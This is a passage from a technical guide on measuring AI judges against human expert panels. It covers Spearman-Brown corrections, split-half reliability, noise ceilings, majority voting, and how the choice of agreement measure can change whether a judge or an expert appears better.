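
The intended use can determine which panel size to choose. If a hospital will compare the judge's verdicts with one physician's opinion, the relevant size is one. If a benchmark's labels are the means of five experts' ratings, a developer who wants to know how well the judge will reproduce them needs to score the judge against the mean of five experts, and compare that with an expert's score against the mean of five others.

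Researchers can also check whether reference size affects the verdict in their own data by scoring the judge and the held-out experts against references of every size from one to n − 1. If the ratio stays roughly constant, they can use any size as long as they report it. If the ratio changes, the model of signal and error omits something. For example, a judge might follow an interpretation of the rules that most of the profession accepts but a minority rejects. Larger references would reflect the majority's interpretation more reliably, so the judge's advantage could grow with the size of the reference. Researchers can compare nine reference sizes with a panel of ten, but only two with a panel of three.

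## Correcting for panel size with the Spearman-Brown formula

A hospital with three physicians on its panel can compare a held-out physician with at most two colleagues. The Spearman-Brown formula uses the same ratings to predict how well that physician would agree with the average of nine colleagues, or of an unlimited number. The prediction is reliable only if the added colleagues would agree with the panel and with each other about as much as the three physicians agree now.

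Researchers need the Spearman-Brown formula, or a similar correction, to estimate a noise ceiling or to compare baselines from panels of different sizes. If they only want to know whether an AI judge beats an expert, they can avoid the formula by scoring both against the same group of other experts.

### The split-half procedure

The usual way to estimate a panel's reliability is to make two smaller panels out of it:

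1. Divide the experts at random into two halves.
2. Average the ratings within each half, item by item.
3. Correlate the two sets of averages across the items, and call the result r.
4. Calculate 2r / (1 + r), which is the Spearman-Brown formula for a panel twice as large.
5. Repeat with other random splits and average the results.

With four experts and R1 = 0.5, each half contains two experts. The correlation between the means of two equally reliable panels equals the reliability of either one, so r is R2, or 0.67. Step 4 then gives 1.33 / 1.67 = 0.80, which is R4, the expected correlation between the panel's mean and the mean of a hypothetical second panel of four.

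Real panels give a different r for every split. The four experts in the worked example, A to D, can form pairs in three ways:

| Split | Correlation of the half means, r | 2r / (1 + r) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B against C and D | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| A and C against B and D | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A and D against B and C | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The average is 0.82. A researcher who tried only one split could have reported anything from 0.62 to 1.00.

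*Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability* (Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues, 2021) cites a recommendation of at least 5,000 random splits and uses 10,000. Its data come from psychological tasks with over a hundred trials per person. A small panel has far fewer possible splits, with 10 for six experts, 35 for eight and 126 for ten, so a researcher can use every split instead of a random sample.

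Random sampling is necessary when there are too many splits to list. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, a brain-scanning study, used only 10 random splits of its 20 runs of recordings, out of more than 92,000 possible splits. Extra splits take little computation, so there is little reason to stop at 10. But they only reduce the variation that comes from choosing splits at random, not the uncertainty that comes from having few experts or few items.

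The order of averaging can also change the ceiling. Maier and colleagues recommend taking the square root last, which gave a ceiling of 0.91 for the four experts. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* takes the root for each split first, which gives 0.90. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic images look to people, averages the uncorrected correlations after a Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1. For the four experts that method gives 0.97, because the split with r = 0.99 dominates the average. With hundreds of items the splits would differ much less, and so would the three estimates.

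### Pairwise correlation, Cronbach's alpha and intraclass correlation

A researcher can get the same reliability without splitting the panel. The simplest way is to apply the Spearman-Brown formula, with k = 4, to the average pairwise correlation. For the four experts that correlation is 0.52, which gives a reliability of 0.81.

Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists usually report for questionnaires, compares the variance of the experts' total score with the variances of their separate scores:

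alpha = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the experts' variances / variance of their total)

The variances of the four experts' ratings are 2.0, 4.0, 3.2 and 2.8, which add up to 12, and the variance of their summed ratings is 30.8. So alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 12/30.8) = 0.81. If the experts' ratings were uncorrelated, the variance of the sum would also be about 12 and alpha would be about zero. The across-trial variance method for the noise ceiling is the same calculation in another form, once the researcher subtracts each expert's average.

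The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the signal and error variances with an analysis of variance. It has one version for a single rating and another for the mean of k ratings, and the Spearman-Brown formula converts one into the other. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares language models' ratings of meaning with people's, uses this conversion to predict reliability for other numbers of raters.

The routes give different results when some experts are stricter than others. Alpha and the pairwise correlations ignore a constant difference in strictness, while ICC(1,k), the version of ICC in *SCRIBE*, counts it as error. Suppose the experts in the running example also differ in strictness, and the variance of their strictness is half the variance of their errors. For a panel of four, alpha is still 0.80, but ICC(1,4) is 0.73. The right figure is 0.80 if the same four experts rate every report.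 It is 0.73 if each report goes to a different four, because some reports will then score low only because they drew strict experts.

Smaller differences arise when experts use the scale differently. Alpha gives more weight to an expert whose scores are widely spread, while pairwise correlations put everyone on the same scale. Maier and colleagues also prove that, apart from estimation error, the split-half result averaged over all splits is never below the variance method's result. It is higher whenever the two halves' means have different spreads, which is why the split-half method gives 0.82 for the four experts and the variance method gives 0.81.

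On real ratings, the split-half and ICC methods agree closely. In *SCRIBE*, their ceilings differ by at most 0.005. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how people and language models understand abstract concepts, compared the two methods on the same data, with about 30 raters per concept. For 236 abstract words, ICC gave 0.916 and 1,000 random splits gave 0.909. For 119 concrete words, the figures were 0.969 and 0.968. This agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it does not test the prediction for new raters, because both methods used the same raters and the same formula.

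### Moving a baseline to another panel size

The expected leave-one-out baseline is √(R1 × R(n − 1)). Squaring the baseline and dividing by R(n − 1) gives R1, which can then be used to calculate the baseline for another panel size. In the running example, the baseline for five experts is 0.63. Its square is 0.40, and dividing by R4 = 0.80 gives R1 = 0.50. Against nine colleagues, whose mean has a reliability of 0.90, the same expert's expected score is √(0.50 × 0.90) = 0.67.

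The division needs a value for R(n − 1), which the researcher can get from alpha or from random splits. A reader who knows only the published baseline L and the panel size n can solve for R1 instead. With a = L²:

R1 = (a(n − 2) + √(a²(n − 2)² + 4a(n − 1))) / (2(n − 1))

The two hospitals have baselines of 0.58 from three physicians and 0.67 from ten. With L = 0.58 and n = 3, this equation gives R1 = 0.50, which predicts a baseline of 0.67 for ten physicians. Physicians therefore agree with their colleagues equally well at both hospitals.

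The formula can also estimate how well an expert would correlate with a panel as large as the one used for the judge. For the video summaries, the expected correlation between a fourth student like the three who scored them and the mean of all three is 0.83. The judge's correlation of 0.71 is 0.12 lower, about the same gap as when the judge and the students are both compared with pairs of students.

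Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, use the squaring step to estimate a separate reliability for each of 26 people in a brain-scanning experiment. They correlate each person's data with the mean of the other 25, square the result and divide by the reliability of the group mean. They use the reliability for all 26 people where they should use the reliability for 25, which makes the result slightly too low, so they present it as a lower bound. The difference is trivial with 26 people, but with three experts and R1 = 0.5, the same shortcut would give 0.44 instead of 0.5.

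Their ceiling also has to allow for differences among 30 separately trained copies of their neural network. They use the correlation between one copy and the mean of the others as the reliability of a single copy, without squaring it. If the true reliability of one copy were 0.5, this method would give 0.70 and make the final ceiling about 18% too high. An overestimate of that size would hardly affect their conclusions, because the networks' average score in the visual cortex was 0.04, far below the ceiling of 0.25.

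### The missing square root

Suppose a judge correlates at 0.75 with the mean of four experts whose panel reliability is 0.80. The limit on the judge's correlation is √0.80 = 0.89, so the judge has reached 84% of the ceiling. Dividing 0.75 by 0.80 instead would give 94%, which is too high because 0.80 is the limit on the share of variance a judge can explain.

*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart, 2025) is a preprint about this mistake. The mistake is easy to make because split-half reliability is itself a correlation. But it is a correlation between two noisy panels, so noise lowers it twice, while noise lowers a perfect judge's correlation with a panel only once.

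| Calculation | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over the root of reliability, 0.75 / 0.89 | 84% | Yes, for correlation |
| Squared correlation over reliability, 0.56 / 0.80 | 70% | Yes, for variance |
| Correlation over reliability, 0.75 / 0.80 | 94% | No |
| The same ratio squared, (0.75 / 0.80)² | 88% | No |

In a systematic review, van Bree and colleagues found that the mistaken reading was the most common interpretation of ceilings based on split-half reliability. It always overstates the judge's performance, most of all when the experts are noisy. Leaving out the square root inflates the result by 12% at a reliability of 0.80, by 41% at 0.50, and more than threefold at 0.093, the reliability in the audit of occupational tasks.

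Published papers make this mistake in several ways. *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* reports the squared ratio in the last row of the table as the percentage of variance explained. By that formula, a perfect model would explain 125% of the variance when reliability is 0.80. *The Grounding Gap* calls its reliability of 0.909 a ceiling, though the limit for a correlation would be 0.95. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* correctly calculates the ceiling as the square root of ICC(1,k), but in one sentence it wrongly describes ICC(1,k) itself as the correlation an ideal model would reach.

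Many AI judges are noisy too, giving somewhat different scores when they grade the same report twice. If two runs of the judge correlate at 0.90, the highest correlation a single run could have with the four experts is √(0.80 × 0.90) = 0.85. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* makes this kind of adjustment, estimating each model's reliability from the 45 pairwise correlations among ten variants of it. The adjusted figure helps explain why a particular judge falls short, but it is a poor ceiling for judges in general because a developer can reduce the noise by averaging several runs.

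### What the formula assumes and where it fails

The Spearman-Brown formula is usually derived by assuming that experts share a common signal and have independent errors of equal variance. These are strong assumptions to make about three particular people, but weaker ones are enough if the experts are exchangeable. If we repeatedly draw two separate panels of k experts at random from a large pool, the average covariance between the panel means equals the average covariance between two experts. The average variance of a panel mean depends only on that covariance and the average variance of one expert's ratings. Dividing the average covariance by the average variance of a panel mean gives the Spearman-Brown formula, even if some experts in the pool are much noisier than others.

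Apart from independent errors, the main requirement is that the additional experts resemble the ones already on the panel. Suppose three senior physicians have an R1 of 0.5, and the formula predicts a baseline of 0.67 for a panel of ten. If the hospital then recruits a panel of ten trainees whose error variance is twice that of the physicians, the trainees' baseline will be about 0.52.

When a panel has an odd number of experts, splitting it into two unequal groups makes the reliability estimate slightly too low. In the running example, splitting five experts into two and three gives an expected r of 0.71, and 2r / (1 + r) gives 0.828 when the true reliability is 0.833. For three experts, the estimate is 0.73 instead of 0.75. Alpha avoids this error.

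When items have unequal numbers of ratings, there is no single k to put into the formula. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe the places in images looked. The images had a mean of 7.4 ratings and a median of 5. The mean correlation over 2,000 random splits was 0.356, which the formula raises to 0.525 for all the ratings. From this, the paper derives a reliability of 0.138 for a single rating, which corresponds to a k of about seven. Using the median of five would give 0.18. To raise the correlation ceiling to 0.90, a researcher would need about 27 ratings per image by the first estimate and about 20 by the second.

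*SCRIBE* deals with this by drawing eight ratings at random for every item and averaging over 20 such draws. This makes k a known number but wastes some ratings, since some items have as many as 20.

Correlations near or below zero cause worse problems. The formula turns 0.3 into 0.46, but it turns −0.3 into −0.86. When Pronk and colleagues found negative values for one task, they reported the uncorrected correlations instead. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, set the ceiling to zero in such cases. Dividing by a small positive ceiling also produces very large scores. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* used a minimum ceiling of 0.3, since corrected correlations otherwise rose above 1. With that minimum, a judge that scores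 0.20 against an estimated ceiling of 0.15 would get 67% instead of 133%. The lower figure looks more plausible, but it depends on the chosen minimum. It would be better to report that the panel's ratings are too noisy to estimate a ceiling.

The formula also applies only when the panel's verdict is an average. For example, suppose that half of a set of reports deserve to pass, and that each expert gives pass-or-fail verdicts and errs independently on 10% of the reports. Two experts then have a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. From that figure, Spearman-Brown predicts a kappa of 0.84 between the majority votes of two panels of three, but the true value is 0.89, because a majority vote removes isolated errors more effectively than the formula predicts. For rank correlations, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) treats both the correction and its square root as approximations.

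### Corrected figures or observed ones

The argument for reporting only observed values is that every number comes from ratings people gave. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) follows this practice. Its reference line is the average correlation between random halves of the participants over 10,000 splits, with no correction, so readers can understand it without trusting a model of error.

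An uncorrected figure describes a panel half the size of the real one. In the running example with four experts, it is 0.67, so a judge with a correlation of 0.75 with the full panel appears to exceed the limit, even though a perfect judge would score 0.89.

One way to keep to observed data is to report a range. *Linking retinal sampling in neural encoding models to temporal profiles* correlates the mean of five repeated brain recordings with the mean of five others to get a lower bound, and with the mean of all ten to get an upper bound. With four experts and R1 = 0.5, the same method gives 0.67 and 0.91. The true ceiling of 0.89 is near the top of this range, so the midpoint of 0.79 would be too low an estimate.

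Another option is to score the judge against half-panels, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* does alongside its corrected figures. One of its models predicted how answers to 21 survey questions would differ by ideology. Its predictions correlated at 0.47 with a random half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated at only 0.35 with each other. Both comparisons use the same reference size, so the model's lead is not due to a less noisy reference. The lead doesn't show that the model is close to perfect, because the ceiling for predicting a half-sample is √0.35 = 0.59. Calculating that ceiling still requires a statistical model of the error.

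Correcting for panel size is therefore most justified for noise ceilings, where the uncorrected number can be badly wrong and the signal cannot be observed however many experts are recruited. It is also justified for comparing baselines from different studies, provided the experts come from similar populations. For deciding whether a judge beats the experts on its own panel, the correction adds an assumption and has almost no benefit. Readers can make whichever conversion they need if a paper reports the observed baseline, the panel size and R1.

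### A test on larger panels

A researcher whose dataset has many experts per item can test the formula by drawing three experts, predicting the baseline for a panel of 40, and comparing the prediction with the result from the real 40. If the researcher draws the three at random from the same pool, the formula will be nearly right on average whatever the experts are like, for the reason given above. The close match between predicted and measured agreement in Uehara's archive of spoken English is therefore weak evidence that the formula works for new experts.

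Such a test can still show how far off the predictions from individual panels of three are. To learn whether the formula can substitute for new experts, the researcher would have to recruit the large panel separately. For example, the researcher could make the prediction from three physicians at one hospital and test it on 40 physicians from several other hospitals who rate the same reports.

An imperfect prediction is still useful if its typical error is smaller than the correction. In the running example, moving from three experts to 40 should raise the baseline from 0.58 to 0.70. If predictions from many small panels typically missed the measured value by 0.03, correcting would be much better than leaving the baseline at 0.58, but if they typically missed by 0.15, the observed figure would be safer to publish.

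## How the agreement measure changes the baseline

All nine judges that Hisada and colleagues tested scored above the physicians' agreement with each other on macro-F1, but GPT-6.1-Sol did worse than the physicians on a second measure. For this measure, the researchers used the verdicts to calculate a total score for each consultation, dividing the points for the criteria met by the points available. GPT-6.1-Sol's totals were off by 0.261 on average, while the physicians' totals differed from each other by 0.235.

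The judge had the cleaner reference in both comparisons, so an unfair reference is unlikely to explain the reversal. The differences are small, and the physicians' figures cover slightly fewer criteria, but the choice of measure could change the result. In a consultation with ten criteria worth one point each, a judge that gets two wrong agrees with the reference on 80% of the criteria. Its total is still right if it wrongly passes one and wrongly fails the other, but it is two points too high (0.2 of the maximum) if it wrongly passes both.

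Matching the size of the references does not settle this kind of conflict, because the two measures count different things as errors.

### Majority votes

Suppose half of a set of reports deserve to pass, and each expert independently gives the right verdict with probability 0.8. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A majority vote of three is right if all three experts are right, which has probability 0.512, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. That adds up to 0.896. A held-out expert therefore agrees with the vote with probability

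0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.74

| Experts in the vote | Vote is right | Held-out expert's agreement | Held-out expert's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 90% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 94% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 0.60 |

The "vote is right" column also gives the percent agreement of a perfect judge. Two raters who guessed would agree on half of these reports, so kappa is the percent agreement minus 50, divided by 50. Replacing one colleague with an unlimited panel adds only 12 points to the expert's percent agreement but raises kappa by two thirds.

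A vote among an even number of experts can tie, and two experts disagree on 32% of these reports. Ties can be broken at random, as in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021). A vote of two is then right 80% of the time, the same as one expert, and a vote of four is right 90% of the time, the same as a vote of three. The fourth expert can change the result only by turning a two-to-one majority into a tie, and the majorities that become ties are right exactly half the time. So a panel of five, with four experts voting, gives the same baseline as a panel of four, with three voting.

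Discarding the ties has a bigger effect. If a researcher keeps only the reports on which the two remaining experts agree, their shared verdict is right 94% of the time, and the held-out expert's agreement rises from 68% to 76%, although the expert is no better than before. The comparison is fair only if the judge is scored on the same reduced set of reports, which differs for each held-out expert.

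Some benchmarks use a majority vote to produce the human score rather than the reference labels. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. In one task, people judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the human score of 80% is an average over individual annotators. In another, they judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the human score of 93.6% comes from majority votes of five. Five people who are each right 80% of the time, independently, would reach 94% by majority vote, so the 13.6-point difference doesn't show that people find the word-meaning task harder. A system that was right 90% of the time would score higher than each of the five but lower than their majority vote.

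Voting also exaggerates whichever verdict is more popular. If 60% of experts would pass each report in a set, a judge that passes every report agrees with an individual expert 60% of the time. It agrees with the majority vote of three experts 65% of the time, and with that of a huge panel almost always.

Resnick and colleagues prove that a vote can reverse the ranking of two judges. For example, suppose 20% of the reports would get a pass from every expert, and each of the others would get a pass from 40% of experts.

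| Reference | Judge that passes everything | Judge that fails everything |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 52% | 48% |
| Vote of three | 48% | 52% |
| Vote of a very large panel | 20% | 80% |

Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a judge against one expert at a time and averaging the scores. They make an exception for tasks that have a correct answer and where mistakes in obvious cases are no worse than mistakes in borderline ones. Researchers should then use the correct answers if they can get them. If they can't, no panel size guarantees a correct ranking of the judges. The reversal in the table can happen only if some reports divide the experts more than others. It can't happen in the 80% example if the judges also make independent errors at the same rate on every report.

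### When most criteria are met

On many checklists, a decent answer meets most of the criteria. Suppose the experts are still right 80% of the time, but 90% of the criteria are truly met. Two experts still agree on 68% of the criteria, but most of their "unmet" verdicts are mistakes. Out of 100 criteria, an expert now marks 26 as unmet: 8 of the 10 that really are unmet, and 18 of the 90 that are met.

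The table compares a held-out expert with a judge that never reads the answers and marks every criterion as met.

| Measure | Expert, against one colleague | "All met" judge, against one expert | Expert, against a vote of three | "All met" judge, against a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 68% | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.17 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

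The judge that reads nothing scores higher than the expert on percent agreement but clearly lower on kappa and macro-F1. A paper that reported only percent agreement could therefore recommend a useless judge.

The expert's own figures also depend on the mix of criteria. When half of the criteria are met, the same expert has a kappa of 0.36 and a macro-F1 of 0.68 with one colleague. When 90% are met, kappa falls to 0.17 and macro-F1 to 0.58, although the expert's accuracy is unchanged. A kappa or macro-F1 baseline from one checklist is therefore a poor estimate of the baseline for a checklist with a different share of met criteria.

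Replacing the single colleague with a vote of three raises the held-out expert's macro-F1 from 0.58 to 0.62. The vote makes fewer errors than one colleague and marks fewer criteria as unmet, 18% instead of 26%. F1 for the "met" category rises from 0.78 to 0.83, but F1 for "unmet" rises only from 0.38 to 0.41, because the held-out expert still raises 18 false alarms per 100 criteria.

The gap between percent agreement and kappa was extreme in the study by Hisada and colleagues, where two physicians reviewed the wording of each of 1,020 criteria. The two reviewers agreed 93.7% of the time on whether a criterion needed changes, yet their kappa was close to zero. At least one reviewer objected to 65 criteria, but both almost never objected to the same one. If each had objected to about 3% of the criteria at random, they would still have agreed on about 94%. Hisada and colleagues attribute the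 low kappa to the "prevalence paradox" and treat the high agreement as evidence that the criteria were good, not that the reviewers were reliable. That reading is sensible, but the low kappa also reflects the fact that when one physician saw a problem, the other usually didn't.

### Best-match scoring

Some judges have to produce text, for example by quoting the sentence that contains a mistake or writing a correction. Several answers may be acceptable, so researchers often compare the judge's answer with each expert's and keep the best score.

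When an answer only has to match one of the references, its score depends heavily on how many there are. If an answer matches each reference independently with probability 0.5, it matches at least one of k references with probability 1 − 0.5^k, which is 50% for one reference, 75% for two and 88% for three. With a panel of three, a held-out expert has two references and scores 75%, while an equally good judge with all three scores 88%. For correlation in the running example, the same mismatch made a difference of only 0.03.

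Assuming independence makes the effect look larger than it usually is, because an answer to an easy question will match every reference and an answer to a hard one may match none. If the probability of matching each reference is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the rest, the chance of matching at least one is 59% with two references and 64% with three.

Under the same rule, a pass-or-fail verdict counts as right if any expert gave it, so the judge is marked right on every report where the experts disagree, whichever verdict it gives. If experts are right 80% of the time, a held-out expert scores 84% against two colleagues, and an equally accurate judge scores 89% against three.

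A mismatch of this kind affected the human baseline for *SQuAD* (2016), one of the best-known in language research. Crowdworkers answered questions about Wikipedia articles by selecting a piece of text, and each test question had at least three answers. The researchers treated the second answer as the human prediction and compared it with the others, but they let a model's answer match any of them, including the second. People scored 77.0% on exact matches and 86.8% on F1, which here measures shared words. The best model in the paper had an F1 of 51.0%, so the extra reference could hardly have changed the conclusion that people did better.

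Scoring people against one fewer reference mattered once systems caught up with them. By 2023 the best systems were 8.3 points ahead of people on exact matches, according to Declerck and colleagues, who think the method probably underestimates the human score. If matches were independent, a third reference would raise a score of 77% to 89%, so the missing reference could produce a lead of that size. The real effect is probably smaller, and measuring it would require scoring people and systems against the same number of references.

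*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) had already described a remedy, in a program that scores summaries by their overlap with summaries people wrote. Given M references, the program finds a summary's best match within each set of M − 1 and averages the M results. Lin calls this jackknifing. It gives systems the same number of references to match as a human summary, which can be compared only with the other M − 1.

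*CoQA* (2018), a benchmark of questions in conversations, pointed out the bias in SQuAD's method and scored both people and models by averaging over sets of three answers out of four. People reached an F1 of 88.8, 23.4 points above the best model. *CJRC* (2019), on Chinese court documents, and *MeeQA* (2023), on meeting transcripts, use the same kind of averaging. *ASQA* (2022), which tests long answers to ambiguous questions, still compares human answers with one reference on a ROUGE measure that normally uses two.

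Other benchmarks changed how they choose the human answer. *FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart of SQuAD, uses each of three answers in turn as the human prediction, so the baseline no longer depends on which answer happened to come second. *TyDi QA* (2020), which covers 11 languages, also compares one held-out answer with two others, and describes the result as pessimistic because a correct answer may match neither. It contrasts this with the Natural Questions benchmark, where combining 25 people's annotations into one "super-annotator" raised the human estimate by about 15 points of F1. The higher estimate describes a large group, and an individual might score well below it.

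### A perfect answer that loses

Equal numbers of references make the comparison fairer, but a correct answer still scores badly if nobody on the panel gave it. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) found that F1 severely underestimates the quality of models' answers compared with human judgments, and that adding references improves the estimate.

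In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) collected crowdworkers' corrections of 52 short sentences by language learners and estimated that such a sentence has more than 1,300 different corrections on average. Most of these corrections are rare, but annotators who checked a sample accepted even the rarest 78% of the time.

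Choshen and Abend then simulated a perfect corrector, which always gives a valid correction and picks among the valid ones as people do. Even with 20 references, it would match one of them only about half the time. With the usual two references, its F0.5, a version of F1 that weights precision more than recall, was only 0.42, which was lower than the scores of two existing systems.

Systems can beat the perfect corrector by changing very little. Suppose a program estimates an 80% chance that a phrase is wrong, and its proposed correction has a 70% chance of being valid. If the references cover 20% of valid corrections, the edit has a 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% chance of matching one. Leaving the phrase alone has a 20% chance of being right, so a program that maximises its score will leave the phrase unchanged even though it is probably wrong. Choshen and Abend found that the systems did make far fewer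 changes than people. Edits with few alternatives, such as choosing the right article, are the safest.

Other researchers had proposed dividing each system's score by the human score, treating the human score as a noise ceiling. But a perfect answer's score is a ceiling only if no worse answer can beat it. The division would put the two systems above 100% and leave the ranking unchanged, so systems would still score higher by avoiding difficult corrections.

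### Strictness and distance

With numerical scores, an expert's strictness affects squared error (the average squared difference between a rating and the reference) but not correlation.

In the model of signal and error, a held-out expert and the mean of the other n − 1 experts contain the same signal. Subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves the expert's own error minus the average of the others' errors. These errors are independent, so their variances add up:

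E + E/(n − 1) = E × (1 + 1/(n − 1))

The expected squared error of a left-out expert is 2E for a panel of two, 1.25E for a panel of five and E for an unlimited panel. A judge as noisy as an expert would get 1.2E against all five, so comparing the judge with five experts but each expert with only the other four favours the judge here as well.

The squared-error formula does not include the signal variance S, so a wider range of reports raises correlations but does not change the squared error, if the experts score all the reports equally carefully. A squared-error baseline from one set of reports therefore applies to another set better than a correlation does, if both sets use the same scoring scale.

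If the experts also differ in strictness, with a variance half that of their errors, the expected squared error for a panel of five rises by half, from 1.25E to 1.875E. The correlation baseline stays at 0.63 in the running example.

This difference between the measures can help or hurt a judge. The table assumes five equally strict experts, sets both S and E to 1, and compares each rater with the mean of four experts.

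| Rater | Correlation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out expert | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Judge that knows the signal but scores 1.5 points too high | 0.89 | 2.50 |
| Judge as noisy as an expert, with scores pulled halfway to the average | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Judge that gives every report the average score | Undefined | 1.25 |

The generous judge has the highest possible correlation but twice the expert's squared error. It is the best rater in the table for ranking reports, but if reports need a 6 to pass, it would pass many that should fail. The developer can easily correct a constant offset by comparing the judge with experts on a separate set of reports and subtracting the average difference from the judge's scores.

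The cautious judge's squared error is 40% lower than an expert's simply because it avoids extreme scores, such as a 2 or a 9, and so avoids large misses. An expert could get the same improvement by pulling their own scores halfway to the average. This case is more troubling because a developer who sees only the squared error might conclude that the judge understands the reports better than physicians do. Reporting the correlation as well would show that the judge's scores and an expert's are equally informative.

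### Using one measure throughout

The judge's score, the leave-one-out baseline and the noise ceiling are comparable only if the researcher computes all three with the same measure, on the same items, and with the same rule for combining experts and breaking ties. The researcher should also choose the measure before seeing the results, because in several of the examples above, choosing it afterwards would let them make either the judge or the expert win.

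The choice of agreement measure should depend on how the judge will be used. A judge that selects the best of several reports needs to rank them correctly, and correlation is a reasonable test of that. A judge that looks for rare safety failures needs a measure that separates the failures from everything else, such as F1 for the "unmet" category. A developer who uses only the total scores has good reason to prefer the judge with smaller errors in the totals, even if another judge agrees with physicians on more individual criteria.

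Many of these measures have no simple formula for the baseline, but resampling avoids the need for one and works with any measure a researcher can program. Resnick and colleagues repeatedly divide a panel into experts who compete and experts who serve as the reference. They combine the competitors' verdicts, score the result and the judge against the same reference, and average the scores over up to 200 divisions.

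The method can also estimate how many experts it takes to match a judge, which Resnick and colleagues call the judge's rater equivalence. In the 80% example, a vote of two experts agrees with another expert 68% of the time, and a vote of three does so 74% of the time. A judge that agrees 71% of the time is therefore equivalent to about 2.5 experts. This estimate is too high if the researcher combines the experts' verdicts badly, and it tends to be too high when there are few items. With a panel of five, at most four experts can be combined for comparison with the judge, so the method can't measure the equivalence of a judge that beats all four together.

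Resampling is less helpful for the noise ceiling, since no way of splitting the panel produces a perfect judge. Researchers can simulate one, as Choshen and Abend did, but they need to check that no worse judge can outscore it. An easy precaution is to score a few deliberately bad judges, such as one that marks every criterion as met or gives every report the average score. If one of these scores as well as the experts, they need a different measure.

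## When experts disagree for reasons other than random error

Every formula so far has treated the error in an expert's ratings as random and independent, like a slip that no colleague makes and that the same expert would not repeat a month later. Real panels can depart from this assumption in at least three ways:

- Experts can differ consistently. One physician may always worry more about side effects than her colleagues do.
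- Experts can share an error. A whole panel may have learned the same outdated rule.
- An item can have no single right answer. A report may reasonably pass or fail.

The leave-one-out baseline still describes how well the experts agreed. The noise ceiling is harder to interpret, because it depends on which parts of the disagreement a judge could or should predict.

### Stable differences between experts

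To allow for stable differences between experts, we can split the error variance E into two parts. Taste, with variance T, is the part of an expert's deviation that would recur if the expert rated the same report again, and carelessness, with variance C, is the rest. In the running example, suppose the variances are 0.5 for the signal, 0.3 for taste and 0.2 for carelessness.

A judge that predicted each expert's ratings separately, using both the true signal and that expert's personal taste, would correlate with each expert at √(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.89. The leave-one-out baseline is 0.63 for five experts and rises only to 0.71 for an unlimited panel, because the colleagues' mean contains no information about the held-out expert's personal taste.

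The same problem explains why the estimates Maier and colleagues tested were too low when each trial came from a different person. They count any reliable brain response to a stimulus as signal, even if other people respond differently, so both the leave-one-out correlation and the trial-to-mean correlation settle below the true ceiling, however many people take part. In simulations designed to resemble the *Sherlock* recordings, the trial-to-mean correlation fell below the ceiling from about eight people onwards, so Maier and colleagues warn against using it as an upper bound in such studies. Leave-one-out prediction can in principle reach the ceiling, because a regression can learn whose responses resemble whose, but in the simulations it also levelled off far too low.

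They attribute the bias in the two correlations to models that make a separate prediction for each trial. A method that makes one prediction for all trials, such as representational similarity analysis, avoids it.

Maier and colleagues do not discuss AI judges, but their reasoning suggests that most judges avoid the bias too. An ordinary judge gives each report one score, so it can't match both a physician who gives a 3 and another who gives a 7. Its highest expected correlation with an expert drawn from the profession is √0.5 = 0.71, the value the leave-one-out baseline approaches. Differences in taste among experts lower this ceiling just as careless scoring does. The ceiling of 0.89 applies only if a developer personalises the judge, for example by showing it one physician's past ratings and asking it to imitate her.

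### A ceiling for the panel and a ceiling for the profession

Taste also affects the ceiling for predicting a panel's mean. The average of five experts' tastes has a variance of 0.3/5 = 0.06, and a judge could learn that average from the panel's earlier ratings. There are therefore two ceilings:

- for a judge that knows this panel's stable opinions, √((S + T/n) / (S + E/n))
- for a judge that knows only the profession's signal, √(S / (S + E/n)), which is the familiar √Rn

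| Experts in the panel | Ceiling for this panel | Ceiling for the profession |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The across-trial variance method estimates the right-hand column. Maier and colleagues want the left-hand column, so they call the result an underestimate and note that the true value could be anywhere between it and 1. For five experts, the true value would be 0.91 if all the disagreement came from carelessness and 1 if it all came from taste.

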